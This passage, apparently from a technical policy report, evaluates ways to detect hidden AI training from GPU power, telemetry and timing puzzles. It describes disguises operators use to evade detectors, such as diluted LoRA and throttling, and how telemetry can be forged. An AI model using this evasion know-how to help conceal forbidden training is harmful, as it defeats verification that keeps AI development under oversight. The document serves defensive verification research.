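In the second part of the experiment, Gargiulo and Kulp acted as a dishonest operator trying to hide training. They ran each of four disguises ten times on each of the seventeen models, which produced another 680 recordings. The chunked optimiser breaks the update into pieces, and throttling slows the work down. Dilution mixes real training steps with inference run only as cover. Diluted LoRA does the same with LoRA's smaller updates.

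They tested three versions of the detector. The first was fitted only to honest recordings. The second, "hardened" version was also fitted to examples of disguised training, but not to the disguise it was tested on. The third was fitted to all four disguises and tested on models that were not in its examples.

| Work recorded | Fitted to honest work only | Hardened, new disguise | Hardened, new model |
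|---|---|---|---|
| Honest training | 94–100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chunked optimiser | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% | 100% |
| Dilution | 80–100% | 99–100% | 100% |
| Diluted LoRA | 30–74% | 48–88% | 86–100% |
| Diluted LoRA, with the added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

The entries are detection rates for five-second recordings. Each range is a 95% interval for the average over models. Gargiulo and Kulp computed it by repeatedly drawing seventeen models at random from their seventeen, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the average varied. A range as wide as 48 to 88% means the result depends heavily on which models are in the sample.

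The chunked optimiser failed completely as a disguise, even against the detector trained only on honest examples. This is a little surprising, because chunking disrupts the part of training that stands out most. Either the pieces of the update remain recognisable, or the backward pass, which inference also lacks, is enough for the forests to identify training.

Diluted LoRA was the hardest disguise to detect. Hardening helped, but the detector might still have missed between an eighth and half of the recordings when its examples didn't include this disguise. When they did, detection rose to 86–100%, even though the models were now new to the detector. Gargiulo and Kulp conclude that a new disguise is a bigger problem for the detector than a new model.

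A forest sets its boundaries from the examples it was fitted on, which helps to explain this. A different model changes how long the forward pass, backward pass and update last, but they still run in the same order and put the same kinds of demand on the chip. Because the features leave out the overall level, a 14-billion-weight model can look much like an 8-billion-weight one. A disguise, however, changes the share of time spent on each kind of work. In a diluted LoRA recording, the update takes up only about 1% of the five seconds, and most of the rest is real inference. Its features therefore fall on the side of the boundary where the fitting examples were inference. Refitting the forest with examples of disguised training could move that boundary.

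Even the "new disguise" test is somewhat lenient. The detector tested on diluted LoRA had already been trained on ordinary dilution, a closely related disguise, and still had trouble detecting it. A disguise unlike any of the other three might be even harder to detect.

### What the disguises cost

Each disguise slows training down. Gargiulo and Kulp measured the loss as

loss = 1 − (real training tokens per second in disguise ÷ tokens per second in honest full fine-tuning)

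Over four models, the losses ranged from 28% to 69%, so an operator would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times the normal chip time. Diluted LoRA, the disguise that worked best, also caused large losses: 34% on GPT-OSS and 62 to 69% on the other three models. These figures understate its drawbacks. They are measured against full fine-tuning, which is much slower than undisguised LoRA, so someone who would have been content with LoRA loses more. They also leave out the limit LoRA places on what the model can learn from each token, because it adjusts so few weights.

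That limit matters for rules based on training compute, because a developer building a large model from scratch has to set all of its weights, and LoRA is poorly suited to that. The disguise that most often escaped the detector therefore suits adapting an existing model better than the very large runs that most thresholds target. Gargiulo and Kulp identify the missing case as a disguise that can change the weights as freely as full fine-tuning and is still hard to detect.

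These losses don't show how much evasion would slow training in general, because nobody tried to make the disguises efficient. Scher and Thiergart imagined a government accepting a slowdown of 20%. All of the measured losses are larger, but a government that badly wanted a forbidden model and had chips to spare might accept using three times as much chip time.

### A rule for the optimiser-update dip

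The forests miss diluted LoRA because most of their features summarise the whole recording. An event that takes up 1% of a five-second recording, about 50 milliseconds, hardly changes those features. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule based on the single quietest moment instead. The rule applies only to recordings the forests labelled as inference, and it can change that label to training.

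The rule measures the strength of the signal every half millisecond, averages it over 20 milliseconds at a time, and compares the lowest average with the typical strength:

dip depth = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median strength)

If the typical strength is 100 and the lowest average is 32, the depth is 0.68, which is about the median for the diluted LoRA recordings. Steady forward and backward passes give a depth near zero. Surrounding the update with more inference as cover dilutes an overall average but does not change the lowest point.

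A card that briefly goes idle also produces a dip. To exclude idle dips, the rule requires more than half of the signal power around the lowest point to lie below 10,000 cycles a second. Optimiser updates meet that condition. When the card is idle, most of the remaining signal is high-frequency noise and a tone at 500,000 cycles a second.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth to the smallest value at which the rule relabelled none of the honest inference and non-AI recordings. That value was 0.40 for the detector fitted only to honest work and 0.32 for the hardened detector facing a new disguise. The rule raised detection of diluted LoRA from 30–74% to 90–100% with the first detector, and from 48–88% to 98–100% with the hardened one.

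The rule adds no false alarms on the recordings used to set its threshold, but this is true by construction and doesn't show how the rule performs on other recordings. In a fairer check, reported in the appendix, Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold on part of the honest recordings and counted false alarms on the rest. The rule raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for the detector fitted to honest work and by 2.5 points for the hardened detector.

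An extra 2.5 points amounts to 18 more false flags an hour on every card doing permitted work. Ignoring isolated flags would remove most of them if they occurred at random, but they may be concentrated in one workload. The dataset has 420 recordings of inference and non-AI work, so 2.5% is about ten recordings, the same number that a single workload contributes. If one workload caused most of the errors, a card running it would set off the alarm continuously.

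Permitted work in a real data centre would also be more varied than the recordings used to set the threshold. Those recordings contain no decode, which is limited by memory access, like the optimiser update. A chatbot server switches between prefill and decode as requests arrive, and nobody has ruled out that these switches produce the same kind of dips. A forest that Kimpson hardened by the same method labelled every prefill window in his later recordings as training, which suggests that hardening can cause errors on work outside the examples.

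The 98% needs a further qualification because Gargiulo and Kulp wrote the rule after they had seen diluted LoRA defeat the forests. The forests in the "new disguise" test had no examples of diluted LoRA, but Gargiulo and Kulp knew what the rule had to detect. The result shows that the update remains visible in the current under this disguise, and that a detector can find it when its designers know where to look. It is weaker evidence that a detector would recognise a disguise nobody has thought of yet.

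### An operator who studies the detector

An operator would probably know how the detector works, because two governments that distrust each other would both want to inspect it before accepting its results. Gargiulo and Kulp have also published their recordings. An operator could therefore rebuild the detector, test disguises in private and use only those that evaded it. The four disguises in the experiment were reasonable first attempts that had not been selected this way, and the paper presents the experiment as a source of initial insights rather than a thorough test.

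Rahman and Tajdari went further, running five rounds in which they designed new disguises to exploit the current detector's weaknesses and then refitted it. Their most successful disguise, also a form of diluted LoRA, reduced detection to 43%. Gargiulo and Kulp compare this with their own 48–88% and suggest that the faster probe makes evasion harder. It may, and their windows were also shorter. But Rahman and Tajdari designed their disguise with knowledge of the detector, while Gargiulo and Kulp did not, so the comparison probably overstates the probe's advantage.

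All 1,610 recordings come from one card, and a detector fitted to it might do worse on another H200, let alone on a different chip. Larger models are trained on many cards at once, which often divide the optimiser update so that each card changes only its share of the weights. This would shorten the dip that both the forests and the added rule depend on. The pauses for exchanging gradients might make up for this by giving the detector something else to find, but recordings from a single card cannot show whether they would.

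For an honest operator with a few models on one card, five seconds of current measurements are usually enough to recognise training. For a dishonest one, the experiment shows only that some obvious disguises fail, and that the best of the four slows training considerably and still leaves a trace in the current. Either way, the method needs a probe at each card that the verifier controls, and probably inspectors who stay on site. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* doubts that real agreements will often allow such close access.

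## Do the chip's own sensors do as well, and can they be believed?

A verifier could use the sensors already built into the cards instead of fitting a probe to each one. NVIDIA's chips report their own power draw, temperature and activity through a software library called NVML. In June 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether these readings can show that a chip is training. On ordinary work, their detector was about as accurate as the current probe. But the readings pass through the operator's software, so a verifier can use them only if something stops the operator from changing them.

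### Nine readings a second

The detector uses nine signals, each read once a second. They are the percentages of time that the chip and its memory are busy, the amount of memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out over the link to the host computer. Reading them does not noticeably slow the chip, but more detailed profiling would. An earlier system, WAVE, read counters for each small program on the chip, which added 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time.

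Rahman and Tajdari recorded about 117 GPU-hours of data from 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre accelerator. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The other 185 include physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Nearly half of the training runs (421) were disguised.

The detector computes 166 features from each 30-second window and passes them to a random forest. It labelled 98.2% of windows correctly as training or not training, with a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-alarm rate of 3.06%. At 120 windows an hour, a chip doing only permitted work would set off about four false alarms an hour. Accuracy was almost the same, 98.15%, with five-second windows, which each hold only 45 numbers, compared with millions from the probe.

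The 98.2% comes from a test on new runs, which is easier than a test on new kinds of work. Rahman and Tajdari put all windows from a run in either the fitting data or the test data, but the fitting data could include other runs of the same workload or disguise. When they used only undisguised work and left one workload at a time out of the fitting data, accuracy averaged 97.6%. Their recordings do not include a server answering many users at once, so nobody knows how often an ordinary chatbot service would set off this detector.

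The detector worked well on GPU models it had not been fitted on. The researchers fitted it on eight models and tested it on a ninth, repeating this until each of the nine had been left out once. Accuracy was 100% for eight of the nine left-out models and at least 99.4% for the B200. Fitting on a single model worked less well. A detector fitted on one data-centre chip was usually over 90% accurate on another, but one fitted on a consumer card was often less than 50% accurate on data-centre chips. A verifier would therefore need recordings from a range of chips, though perhaps not from every model it inspects. The tests on left-out models may slightly overstate accuracy, since many of the workloads had also run on the other eight models.

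### How much of this is due to power?

Power is only one of the nine signals. Rahman and Tajdari call it a valuable feature but do not report how much it contributes, or how accurate the detector would be with power alone or without it. The 98.2% is therefore not an estimate of what a power meter would achieve.

Thirteen of the detector's 166 features are basic statistics of power, such as its average and spread, and each of the other eight signals has thirteen such statistics too. Five more features measure how much the power signal repeats itself, others come from a search for longer cycles in it, and a few combine power with other signals. The version meant for deployment, like the detector for the current probe, first separates AI work from everything else, relying heavily on levels of power and memory use. It then separates training from inference using only how the signals change over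 time.

A measure of how hard the chip is working would often fail to distinguish training from inference. On an H100, Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations that were not training, mostly inference, and calculated how many operations the chip performed per byte it fetched. In 101 of them, this ratio fell within the range for training, and for some prompt-reading jobs it matched almost exactly.

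At one reading a second, though, the detector can't follow the step rhythm of a run that updates its weights every second, so it must be using slower changes or signals other than power. Memory use is a likely signal. In the last round of the experiment, the researchers improved the detector by adding features that describe how memory fills during the first 30 seconds of a job, which a meter on the power cable can't measure.

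### Five rounds of disguise and detection

The five rounds of disguising and refitting produced 20 families of disguise. Once the detector had examples of a family, it caught every case in that family. The table gives the detection rates when the detector had no examples of the family.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Before refitting | After refitting on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily training uses the chip | 6–96% | 59–100% |
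| 2 | Using less memory, or imitating non-AI work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one GPU | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Training spread over several GPUs | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the detector | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The refitted detector caught 95.2% on average across the 18 families in the first four rounds, and 92.2% when the two from the fifth round are included. Both averages weight every family equally, but an operator would presumably use only the family that best evades detection, so the 43% caught for diluted LoRA is more relevant.

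Even that figure assumes that the verifier has already seen something similar. Before the researchers last refitted the detector, the best disguise of the fifth round escaped detection 94% of the time. The detector improved because the researchers, who played both sides, gave it labelled examples of related disguises. A real verifier would have such examples only if it had caught the operator by other means or invented the disguise itself. Rahman and Tajdari describe the fifth round as a disaster scenario in which the developer has stolen the classifier. That scenario seems less remote if governments insist on inspecting the detector first.

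A detection rate of 43% might still be enough over a long run, but that figure is an average, and the detector may not flag 43% of the windows in every disguised run. If it does, a verifier who counted flags for an hour would expect about 52, compared with four from permitted work. But it may instead flag nearly every window in some versions of the disguise and almost none in others, and then recording for longer would not help catch the versions it misses.

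The multi-GPU result matters most for large training runs. On machines with up to eight GPUs, the detector caught 99.6 to 100% of disguised training, even when it had no examples of that disguise. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the data that GPUs must exchange during training, which they say the detector learned to recognise. None of its nine signals measures traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, so it must have detected the exchange indirectly, perhaps from its effect on power or activity. The four multi-GPU disguises also come from the fourth round, before the researchers gave the evader access to the detector's internals. Nobody has yet tried a disguise designed with that access on several GPUs, or any disguise on several connected machines.

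### Can an operator hide the energy that training uses?

Rahman and Tajdari also argue that evasion has a physical limit. By a standard approximation, a chip performs about two operations per weight to run one token forward through a model, and about four more for the backward pass. Training on a token therefore takes about six operations per weight, three times as many as running it forward. From this they infer that training on a given number of tokens uses three times as much energy as inference on the same number. An operator can spread that energy over more time or more chips, or can train less, but can't remove it without giving up the weight updates. They conclude that evaders may learn to defeat other features, but that energy will remain a reliable sign of training.

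The count of operations is sound for ordinary training but too high for LoRA. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed, so the chip can skip one of the two multiplications for each of them in the backward pass, and the ratio of training to inference operations is closer to two than three. This makes LoRA, already the best disguise in the experiment, harder to detect from its energy use as well.

A larger problem is that the argument compares training and inference on "the same number of tokens", and a meter does not count tokens. A chip does three times the work when it trains on a token as when it reads one in a prompt, but it also takes about three times as long, so it need not draw more power. To use the argument, a verifier must know how many tokens the operator processed for permitted purposes.

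Suppose an operator serves a model with 70 billion weights. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open Swiss model of that size, estimates that training it on 15 trillion tokens took about 5 gigawatt-hours, assuming 560 watts per chip module. That is 1.2 joules per token. At a third of this, running a token forward would take 0.4 joules. Now suppose the meter records 36 billion joules in a day, or 10 megawatt-hours. The operator might have run 90 billion tokens of permitted inference. It might equally have run 60 billion, using 24 billion joules, and trained on 10 billion more with the remaining 12 billion. The reading is the same in both cases:

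energy = 0.4 × inference tokens + 1.2 × training tokens

A single measurement of the total can't determine how many tokens were used for training and how many for inference, because an operator can always replace three inference tokens with one training token and leave the total unchanged.

The verifier could solve the equation if it could count the permitted tokens independently, say from taps on the network. In the example, a count of 60 billion would leave 12 billion joules unexplained. But the verifier would also have to know the energy per token of the permitted work. At 0.6 joules per token instead of 0.4, the 60 billion tokens would account for the entire reading, and the verifier would see no sign of the hidden training.

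Energy per token varies by far more than that. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran a model with only 1 billion weights on an H200, with 16 prompts of about 4,000 tokens at a time. Each generated token took 7.46 joules when the answers were 10 tokens long, because the energy used to read the prompts was spread over so few tokens, and 0.72 joules when the answers were 512 tokens long. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found that serving 32 requests together instead of one cut the energy per generated token more than twentyfold. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that the lengths of prompts and answers can matter even more than the number of requests served together.

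Fetching data explains much of this. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) models a chip's energy use by adding up what each component uses. On an A100, one operation in the matrix units takes 0.70 picojoules, and fetching one byte from the chip's main memory takes about 105. For a model with 8 billion two-byte weights, the arithmetic for training on one token therefore takes about 0.034 joules. Generating one token for a single user requires fetching all 16 billion bytes, which takes about 1.7 joules, or 50 times as much. When 32 users share the fetching, a generated token still takes nearly twice as much energy as a training token, and the two become equal at about 75 users. This estimate leaves out idle power and much else, but it is enough to show that the three-to-one ratio applies to reading text and can be reversed for generating text, which is what a chatbot does most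 of the time.

Energy is also an inconsistent measure of computation in training. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, trained models on six kinds of GPU with batches of different sizes. An A100 did useful arithmetic at 0.4% of its top speed and drew 189 watts with one text per batch, but reached 28% and drew 307 watts with 128 texts. Each useful operation therefore took about 43 times as much energy with the smaller batch.

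The argument still has some force for very large runs. Spread over the 90 days that the *Apertus* developers consider realistic, 5 gigawatt-hours is an average of 2.3 megawatts. A company that used 100 megawatts for inference could hide that much within a small error in the estimate of its energy per token. A run of 10²⁶ operations at the same efficiency would need about 34 megawatts for 90 days, which is much harder to pass off as customers' requests. Kimpson and colleagues have derived formal limits on how much hidden computation is consistent with an energy reading. Rahman and Tajdari are probably right that training uses energy an operator can't avoid, but a verifier can't attribute that energy to training without a good account of everything else the chips did.

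### How accurate are the readings when nobody interferes?

*Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) is the most thorough check of NVIDIA's built-in power sensors, covering more than 70 GPUs. NVIDIA promised accuracy within 5 watts in its documentation, but on the cards that the researchers could compare with an external meter, the error was usually within about 5%, which is 35 watts at 700 watts. Each card's readings rose almost exactly in line with its true power, so comparisons between jobs on the same card were reliable. The size and direction of the error varied from card to card.

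They also found that the A100 and H100 measured power only a quarter of the time. The sensor produced a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading averaged only the last 25. A 50-millisecond optimiser update could fall entirely within the 75-millisecond gap. In one test on an A100, the reported power of the same short program ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on when the sensor was measuring. For loads that switched regularly between high and low power, the error in total energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays between repetitions, so that the sensor measured different parts of the job, reduced the standard deviation to under 5%. Researchers can add these delays to a benchmark, but a verifier can't ask an operator to pause its work.

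*PowerSensor3* (2025), which describes a separate measuring device, notes that a 2023 driver update added power readings without the long averaging, though still only about ten a second. Vellaisamy and colleagues found that the standard power reading on the H100 and H200 averages over a full second, which is too long to capture short events, so they used the chip's running total of energy instead. Ma and colleagues found that the energy total on an H200 matched the sum of its power readings to within 2%. This agreement is some evidence that the software is reliable, but both numbers come from the same board, so an error in its sensor could affect both in the same way.

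Comparisons with outside meters are more informative. Enskat and Wiesner compared the sensors in two GPU models with a meter on the whole machine, and the readings rose and fell together almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99. R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relation to the other explains. A sensor that always read 5% low would give the same R², so this result shows consistency more than accuracy. Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall over 49 runs on a desktop computer. On ordinary work, wall power rose by 0.97 watts for every watt the GPU reported.

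These errors hardly matter for recognising training, because the detector does not use absolute power levels, but they could matter a great deal for energy accounting. If every card's reading at a 100-megawatt site were off by 5% in the same direction, the total would be off by 5 megawatts, more than twice the average power of the *Apertus* run. Errors that differ at random from card to card would largely cancel over thousands of cards, but Yang and colleagues warn that this is not guaranteed.

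### Why an operator can misreport them

The chip's firmware averages each power reading, the driver passes it to NVML, and a monitoring program sends it to the verifier. An operator who controls the computer can alter the reading before it reaches the verifier, or substitute readings recorded during an earlier, permitted job. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an H100 has no sealed log, and that anyone with full control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

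Whether this ruins the method depends on who is checking whom. Rahman and Tajdari consider two kinds of evader. One is a customer who rents chips from a cloud company and controls only the programs it runs. The cloud company controls the rest of the machine and can read the sensors itself, so the method could work for it today. The other owns the machines and wants to deceive a regulator. Against an owner, the researchers require three protections:

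- The verifier's program must read the counters by a route that the operator cannot tamper with, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware.
- The hardware must sign the readings with its own key, in a way that also prevents the operator from sending old ones again.
- The machine must be able to prove that the monitoring program, including the detector inside it, is the approved version. Otherwise an operator could install a detector that labels everything as inference.

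All the detection rates in the study assume that these protections are in place. On-board telemetry therefore loses much of its apparent advantage over a probe, because every chip already has the sensors but lacks the protections needed to trust them. Existing security features are a doubtful substitute. Monfared and colleagues list repeated successful attacks on the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors. They add that NVIDIA does not claim the H100's protected mode resists advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have already broken it cheaply.

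An outside meter could catch some false reports. Of the nine signals, it measures only power, so a verifier could compare its power readings with the chip's and investigate any lasting difference. In the smart-plug test, the meter also detected extra load outside the GPU, which the GPU's sensors had missed. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts under four of the disguises, which kept the main processor busy. The extra load would stand out less on a server with eight 700-watt GPUs. Comparing power readings also would not catch an operator who reported power truthfully but memory use falsely.

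### Timing the chip instead of reading its counters

In February 2026, Monfared and colleagues tried an approach that does not depend on an honest host. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle, times the reply on its own clock, and checks the answer. A chip busy with other work takes longer to reply. An operator who can falsify a counter still can't produce a correct answer unless someone does the computation.

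They tested three puzzles that measure how busy a chip is. One is a search for an input whose hash, a kind of scrambled digest, falls below a target value. Another is a long chain of squarings, in which each step needs the result of the one before. The last uses large matrix multiplications, which occupy the same circuits as AI work. Average solving times rose whenever a language model ran on the same chip:

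| Puzzle | Chip | No other work | 1.1-billion-weight model | 7-billion-weight model | 72-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash search | T4 | 19.0 s | 33.3 s | 51.6 s | Not tested |
| Chain of squarings | T4 | 5.1 s | 6.9 s | 9.3 s | Not tested |
| Matrix multiplication | H100 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s | 3.8 s | 4.7 s |

The time the hash search takes depends on luck, so the verifier would have to average many answers. Solving times follow an exponential distribution, under which an idle T4 would take longer than 51.6 seconds about 7% of the time. The squarings take a much steadier time. In one series, they averaged 5.2 seconds with a standard deviation of 0.02 seconds.

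A fourth test measures memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a digest that the chip can compute quickly only if the data is still there. If the operator has moved the data to the host computer to make room for a model, the reply arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. On a chip with 96 gigabytes of memory, the test detected a 48-gigabyte model because the model forced some of the data out. A 9-gigabyte model fits beside the data, so it would not necessarily cause a delay.

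The three continuous puzzles use extra power and slow down permitted work, while the memory test uses almost no power but ties up most of the chip's memory. The puzzles are hard to offload to a different kind of processor, but another GPU of the same model could solve them just as fast. Monfared and colleagues accept this weakness in their setting, but a company with thousands of identical H100s could keep a few free to solve the puzzles for the others.

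They set no thresholds, report no error rates, and describe the timings as indicators of use, not proof. Whenever their tests included competing work, it was inference. A verifier can therefore tell from a slow answer that a supposedly idle chip is busy, but not whether it is training.

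## Can a verifier look for departures from declared work instead?

The detectors described so far look for signs of training, and they do worst on disguises missing from the examples they learned from. A verifier can't collect examples of a disguise that nobody has thought of yet.

A verifier could record power readings while the operator runs its declared work, then flag any later reading that looks different. This declared-work check is the idea behind Scher and Thiergart's baseline. It needs no examples of disguised training, because the detector is trained only on the declared work. Engineers who inspect electronics for tampering have reached the same solution. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) explains that these engineers have trusted devices to measure, but the possible ways of tampering are unknown and perhaps unlimited.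 Fitting a detector only to normal behaviour avoids having to list them.

In November 2026, Kimpson published an experiment on this kind of check. He had found no earlier one that used sensors outside the chip.

### What Kimpson recorded

Kimpson clamped a current probe to the supply of one H200 and recorded for 23.4 hours. All the AI work used one language model with 168 million weights, far smaller than any that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. He also recorded ordinary training, non-AI work and five ways of disguising training. Two mixed training with inference, either by alternating them or by running both at once on the same card. The others changed the timing of training or lowered the card's power limit.

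Kimpson's runs, unlike their five-second recordings, were long enough for hidden training to start and stop during permitted work, so he could test the detector as a continuous monitor. He tested it on one day's recordings, using those from earlier days to build it and some from the following day to set its threshold.

### From a window to an alarm

The detector divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each with 25 features adapted from those of Gargiulo and Kulp. An isolation forest, a method Liu, Ting and Zhou introduced in 2008, then scores how unusual each window is. The method works because unusual points are easy to separate from the rest.

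Each tree in the forest starts with a random sample of declared windows. It picks a feature at random, such as the share of the signal in some frequency band, and divides the sample at a random value of that feature. It then divides each part in the same way, until every window is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. A new window follows the same cuts. If it resembles many declared windows, it takes many cuts to separate it from them. If it doesn't, a few are usually enough. The score averages this over 500 trees:

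score = 2^(−average number of cuts ÷ typical number of cuts)

If the typical number is 10, a window that takes 10 cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes only 5 scores 0.71.

The verifier also needs a threshold above which a score counts as unusual. Kimpson set it so that 5% of the 340 windows in fresh recordings of decode and idle scored above it, which gave 0.629. The check's reference consists of these recordings and the ones used to fit the forest.

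Three flags in five consecutive windows start an alarm, and five unflagged windows in a row end it. During monitoring, a new window starts every second, so three flags can accumulate in about three seconds. Because the windows overlap, one brief oddity in the current can appear in five of them, which makes the rule less strict than it sounds.

### What the check caught

The detector had no examples of any of the disguises. It flagged every window in which training ran side by side with inference, and at least 99.9% of windows under each of the other disguises. On the test day, it flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle windows.

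Kimpson tested it as a continuous monitor on 192 episodes of training, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, hidden between stretches of declared inference. Kimpson left out four that the recording cut short, and the monitor caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of those, an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as caught because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.

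These results held across a range of settings. The monitor still caught all 188 episodes when he set the threshold anywhere from 1% to 10%, or required anywhere from two flags in three windows to five in five.

The false-alarm result is less certain. The monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the card was idle for 8.35 of those hours. The rest was 28 minutes of decode, with no alarms, and the test day had no declared prefill. When a test produces no alarms, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about three divided by the number of hours. For the decode period, that limit is 6.3 false alarms an hour, so the test can't show whether a busy card would cause one false alarm a week or several an hour.

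Declared and hidden work also had similar scores. Declared windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68, while training and non-AI work scored between 0.66 and 0.71. In the side-by-side run that most resembled inference, the lowest window scored 0.658. When Kimpson resampled the threshold recordings to see how far chance might move the threshold, it rose as high as 0.641, only 0.017 below that window's score. He had just two recordings to resample, so the true uncertainty may be greater.

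An operator who studied the detector might close that gap, but Kimpson did not test this. He also did not test diluted LoRA, the disguise that most often defeated the earlier detectors. He had measured detection of the five disguises on the earlier days' recordings before he scored the test day, so only the monitoring results and the false-alarm rates come from recordings he had set aside.

### When the reference is wrong

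An incomplete reference is usually easy to notice. When Kimpson left out prefill, the detector flagged every prefill window, as expected given how differently prefill and decode load the chip. When the reference contained only decode, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the card was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure. The monitor is useless, but the verifier can see that something is wrong and record the missing work.

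A silent failure is worse, because the monitor misses hidden training and raises no alarm on declared work. It can happen without any cheating. In one test, Kimpson fitted the forest to decode alone but set the threshold with both decode and idle. The forest had not been fitted to idle, so idle windows scored very high and raised the threshold to 0.786. Hidden training then scored below it.

| Work used to fit the forest | Work used to set the threshold | Side-by-side training flagged | Hidden episodes | Alarms on declared work |
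|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, prefill, idle | Decode, idle | 100% | All 188 caught | One in 8.8 hours |
| Decode | Decode | 100% | 164 of 188 began during an alarm | Almost constant when idle |
| Decode | Decode, idle | 0% | All 188 missed | None |

A dishonest operator could cause a silent failure by training while the verifier records the reference. The forest may learn to treat training as declared work, or the threshold may be set too high to flag training. Kimpson found that a small amount of training in the reference could be enough, though how much it took depended on the kind of training and where it entered. Afterwards the detector flagged declared work less often, so it seemed to be working better.

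A verifier therefore can't take the absence of an alarm as proof that the operator is doing only the declared work. The most important safeguard is to witness the recordings, so that the operator can't train while they are made. Kimpson did not face this problem, because he made the recordings himself. Scher and Thiergart, who would have inspectors check the code, suggest that the operator could make that access easier to grant by using harmless inputs for the recording, since a model should draw power in much the same way whether it answers questions about sport or cybersecurity.

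The verifier should also record reference data on several days. In a rough check, Kimpson built references from about four minutes of decode on a single day. On average, they flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of the other windows from the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged only 5 of 850 decode windows, each the first window of its run. Idle windows varied more. The detector flagged 9% of them on the day he set the threshold and 0.1% the day before. Those unusual idle windows raised the threshold, which partly explains the low number of false alarms on decode.

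Finally, the verifier should test the monitor with known training. The working detector flagged all of Kimpson's ordinary training, while the one blinded by idle flagged 0.17%, so a single test run would expose the problem. But a detector built from a contaminated reference can still catch ordinary training while missing training mixed with inference. The test therefore has to use training that is about as hard to detect as whatever the operator might hide. This removes some of the method's main attraction, because a verifier can build the detector without examples of disguised training but still needs some to test it.

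### Is it better than a trained classifier?

Kimpson also fitted several classifiers modeled on Gargiulo and Kulp's two-stage forest and tested them on the same recordings. The table shows their results on the hardest side-by-side run and on declared decode.

| Detector | What it learned from | Hidden training flagged | Declared decode flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared-work check | Declared work only | 100% | 0.6% |
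| Classifier with disguises | Declared work, ordinary training, non-AI work and the disguises not under test | 100% | 1.5% |
| Classifier without disguises | Declared work, ordinary training and non-AI work | 100% | 5.3% |
| Classifier fitted to other jobs | 300 separate recordings on the same card | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The classifier with disguises did nearly as well as the declared-work check. It also caught all 188 hidden episodes, but it raised three alarms during the 28 minutes of decode, and its detection rate fell to 76% against one run with irregular timing. Its threshold was fragile because nearly all the declared windows used to set it scored exactly zero, which made the threshold zero. Once the first stage had classified a window as AI work, a vote for training from one of the second stage's 500 trees was enough to flag it.

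Classifiers fitted without examples of the declared work did much worse. The one fitted to other jobs missed almost all of the hardest hidden run and flagged every window of declared prefill. Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two main detectors from their published recordings. The hardened one detected all three side-by-side runs but labelled all of the declared prefill as training. The one fitted only to honest work flagged just 2.4% of prefill but missed the hardest run completely. A verifier could not have told from the fitting data which of these results to expect. Kimpson's equipment and processing differed from Gargiulo and Kulp's, so the comparison may be somewhat unfair to their detectors.

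Training the detector on recordings of the declared work, made on the card being monitored, seems to matter most. A verifier that can get such recordings could use either method. The declared-work check needs no other data to fit, and it had fewer false alarms on decode in this small test.

### What an alarm proves

An alarm from the declared-work check means only that the card did something unlike the recordings, which may not have been training. Non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time, with scores in the same range as training. A higher score is not stronger evidence of training either, because the trees split only within the range of the declared windows. A window far outside that range can therefore score the same as one just beyond it.

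Even an alarm caused by training does not show that anyone produced a model. Kimpson ran training that discarded every update, so the weights never changed, and the detector flagged all of it.

Nuclear inspectors already work with this kind of evidence. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines an anomaly as an unusual observable condition that might result from the diversion of nuclear material or the misuse of safeguarded items. Inspectors follow it up before drawing a conclusion. Baker and colleagues suggest similar steps for AI. The verifier first asks for an explanation, then investigates the chips or staff concerned more closely, and then asks to see more of the operator's code. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some chips during the investigation. An honest operator who had installed new software could resolve the anomaly at the first step if the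 verifier could check the explanation.

An operator could support a forbidden training run without triggering an alarm by declaring inference on a model, running exactly that, and using the output for training elsewhere.

### A cloud provider with many customers

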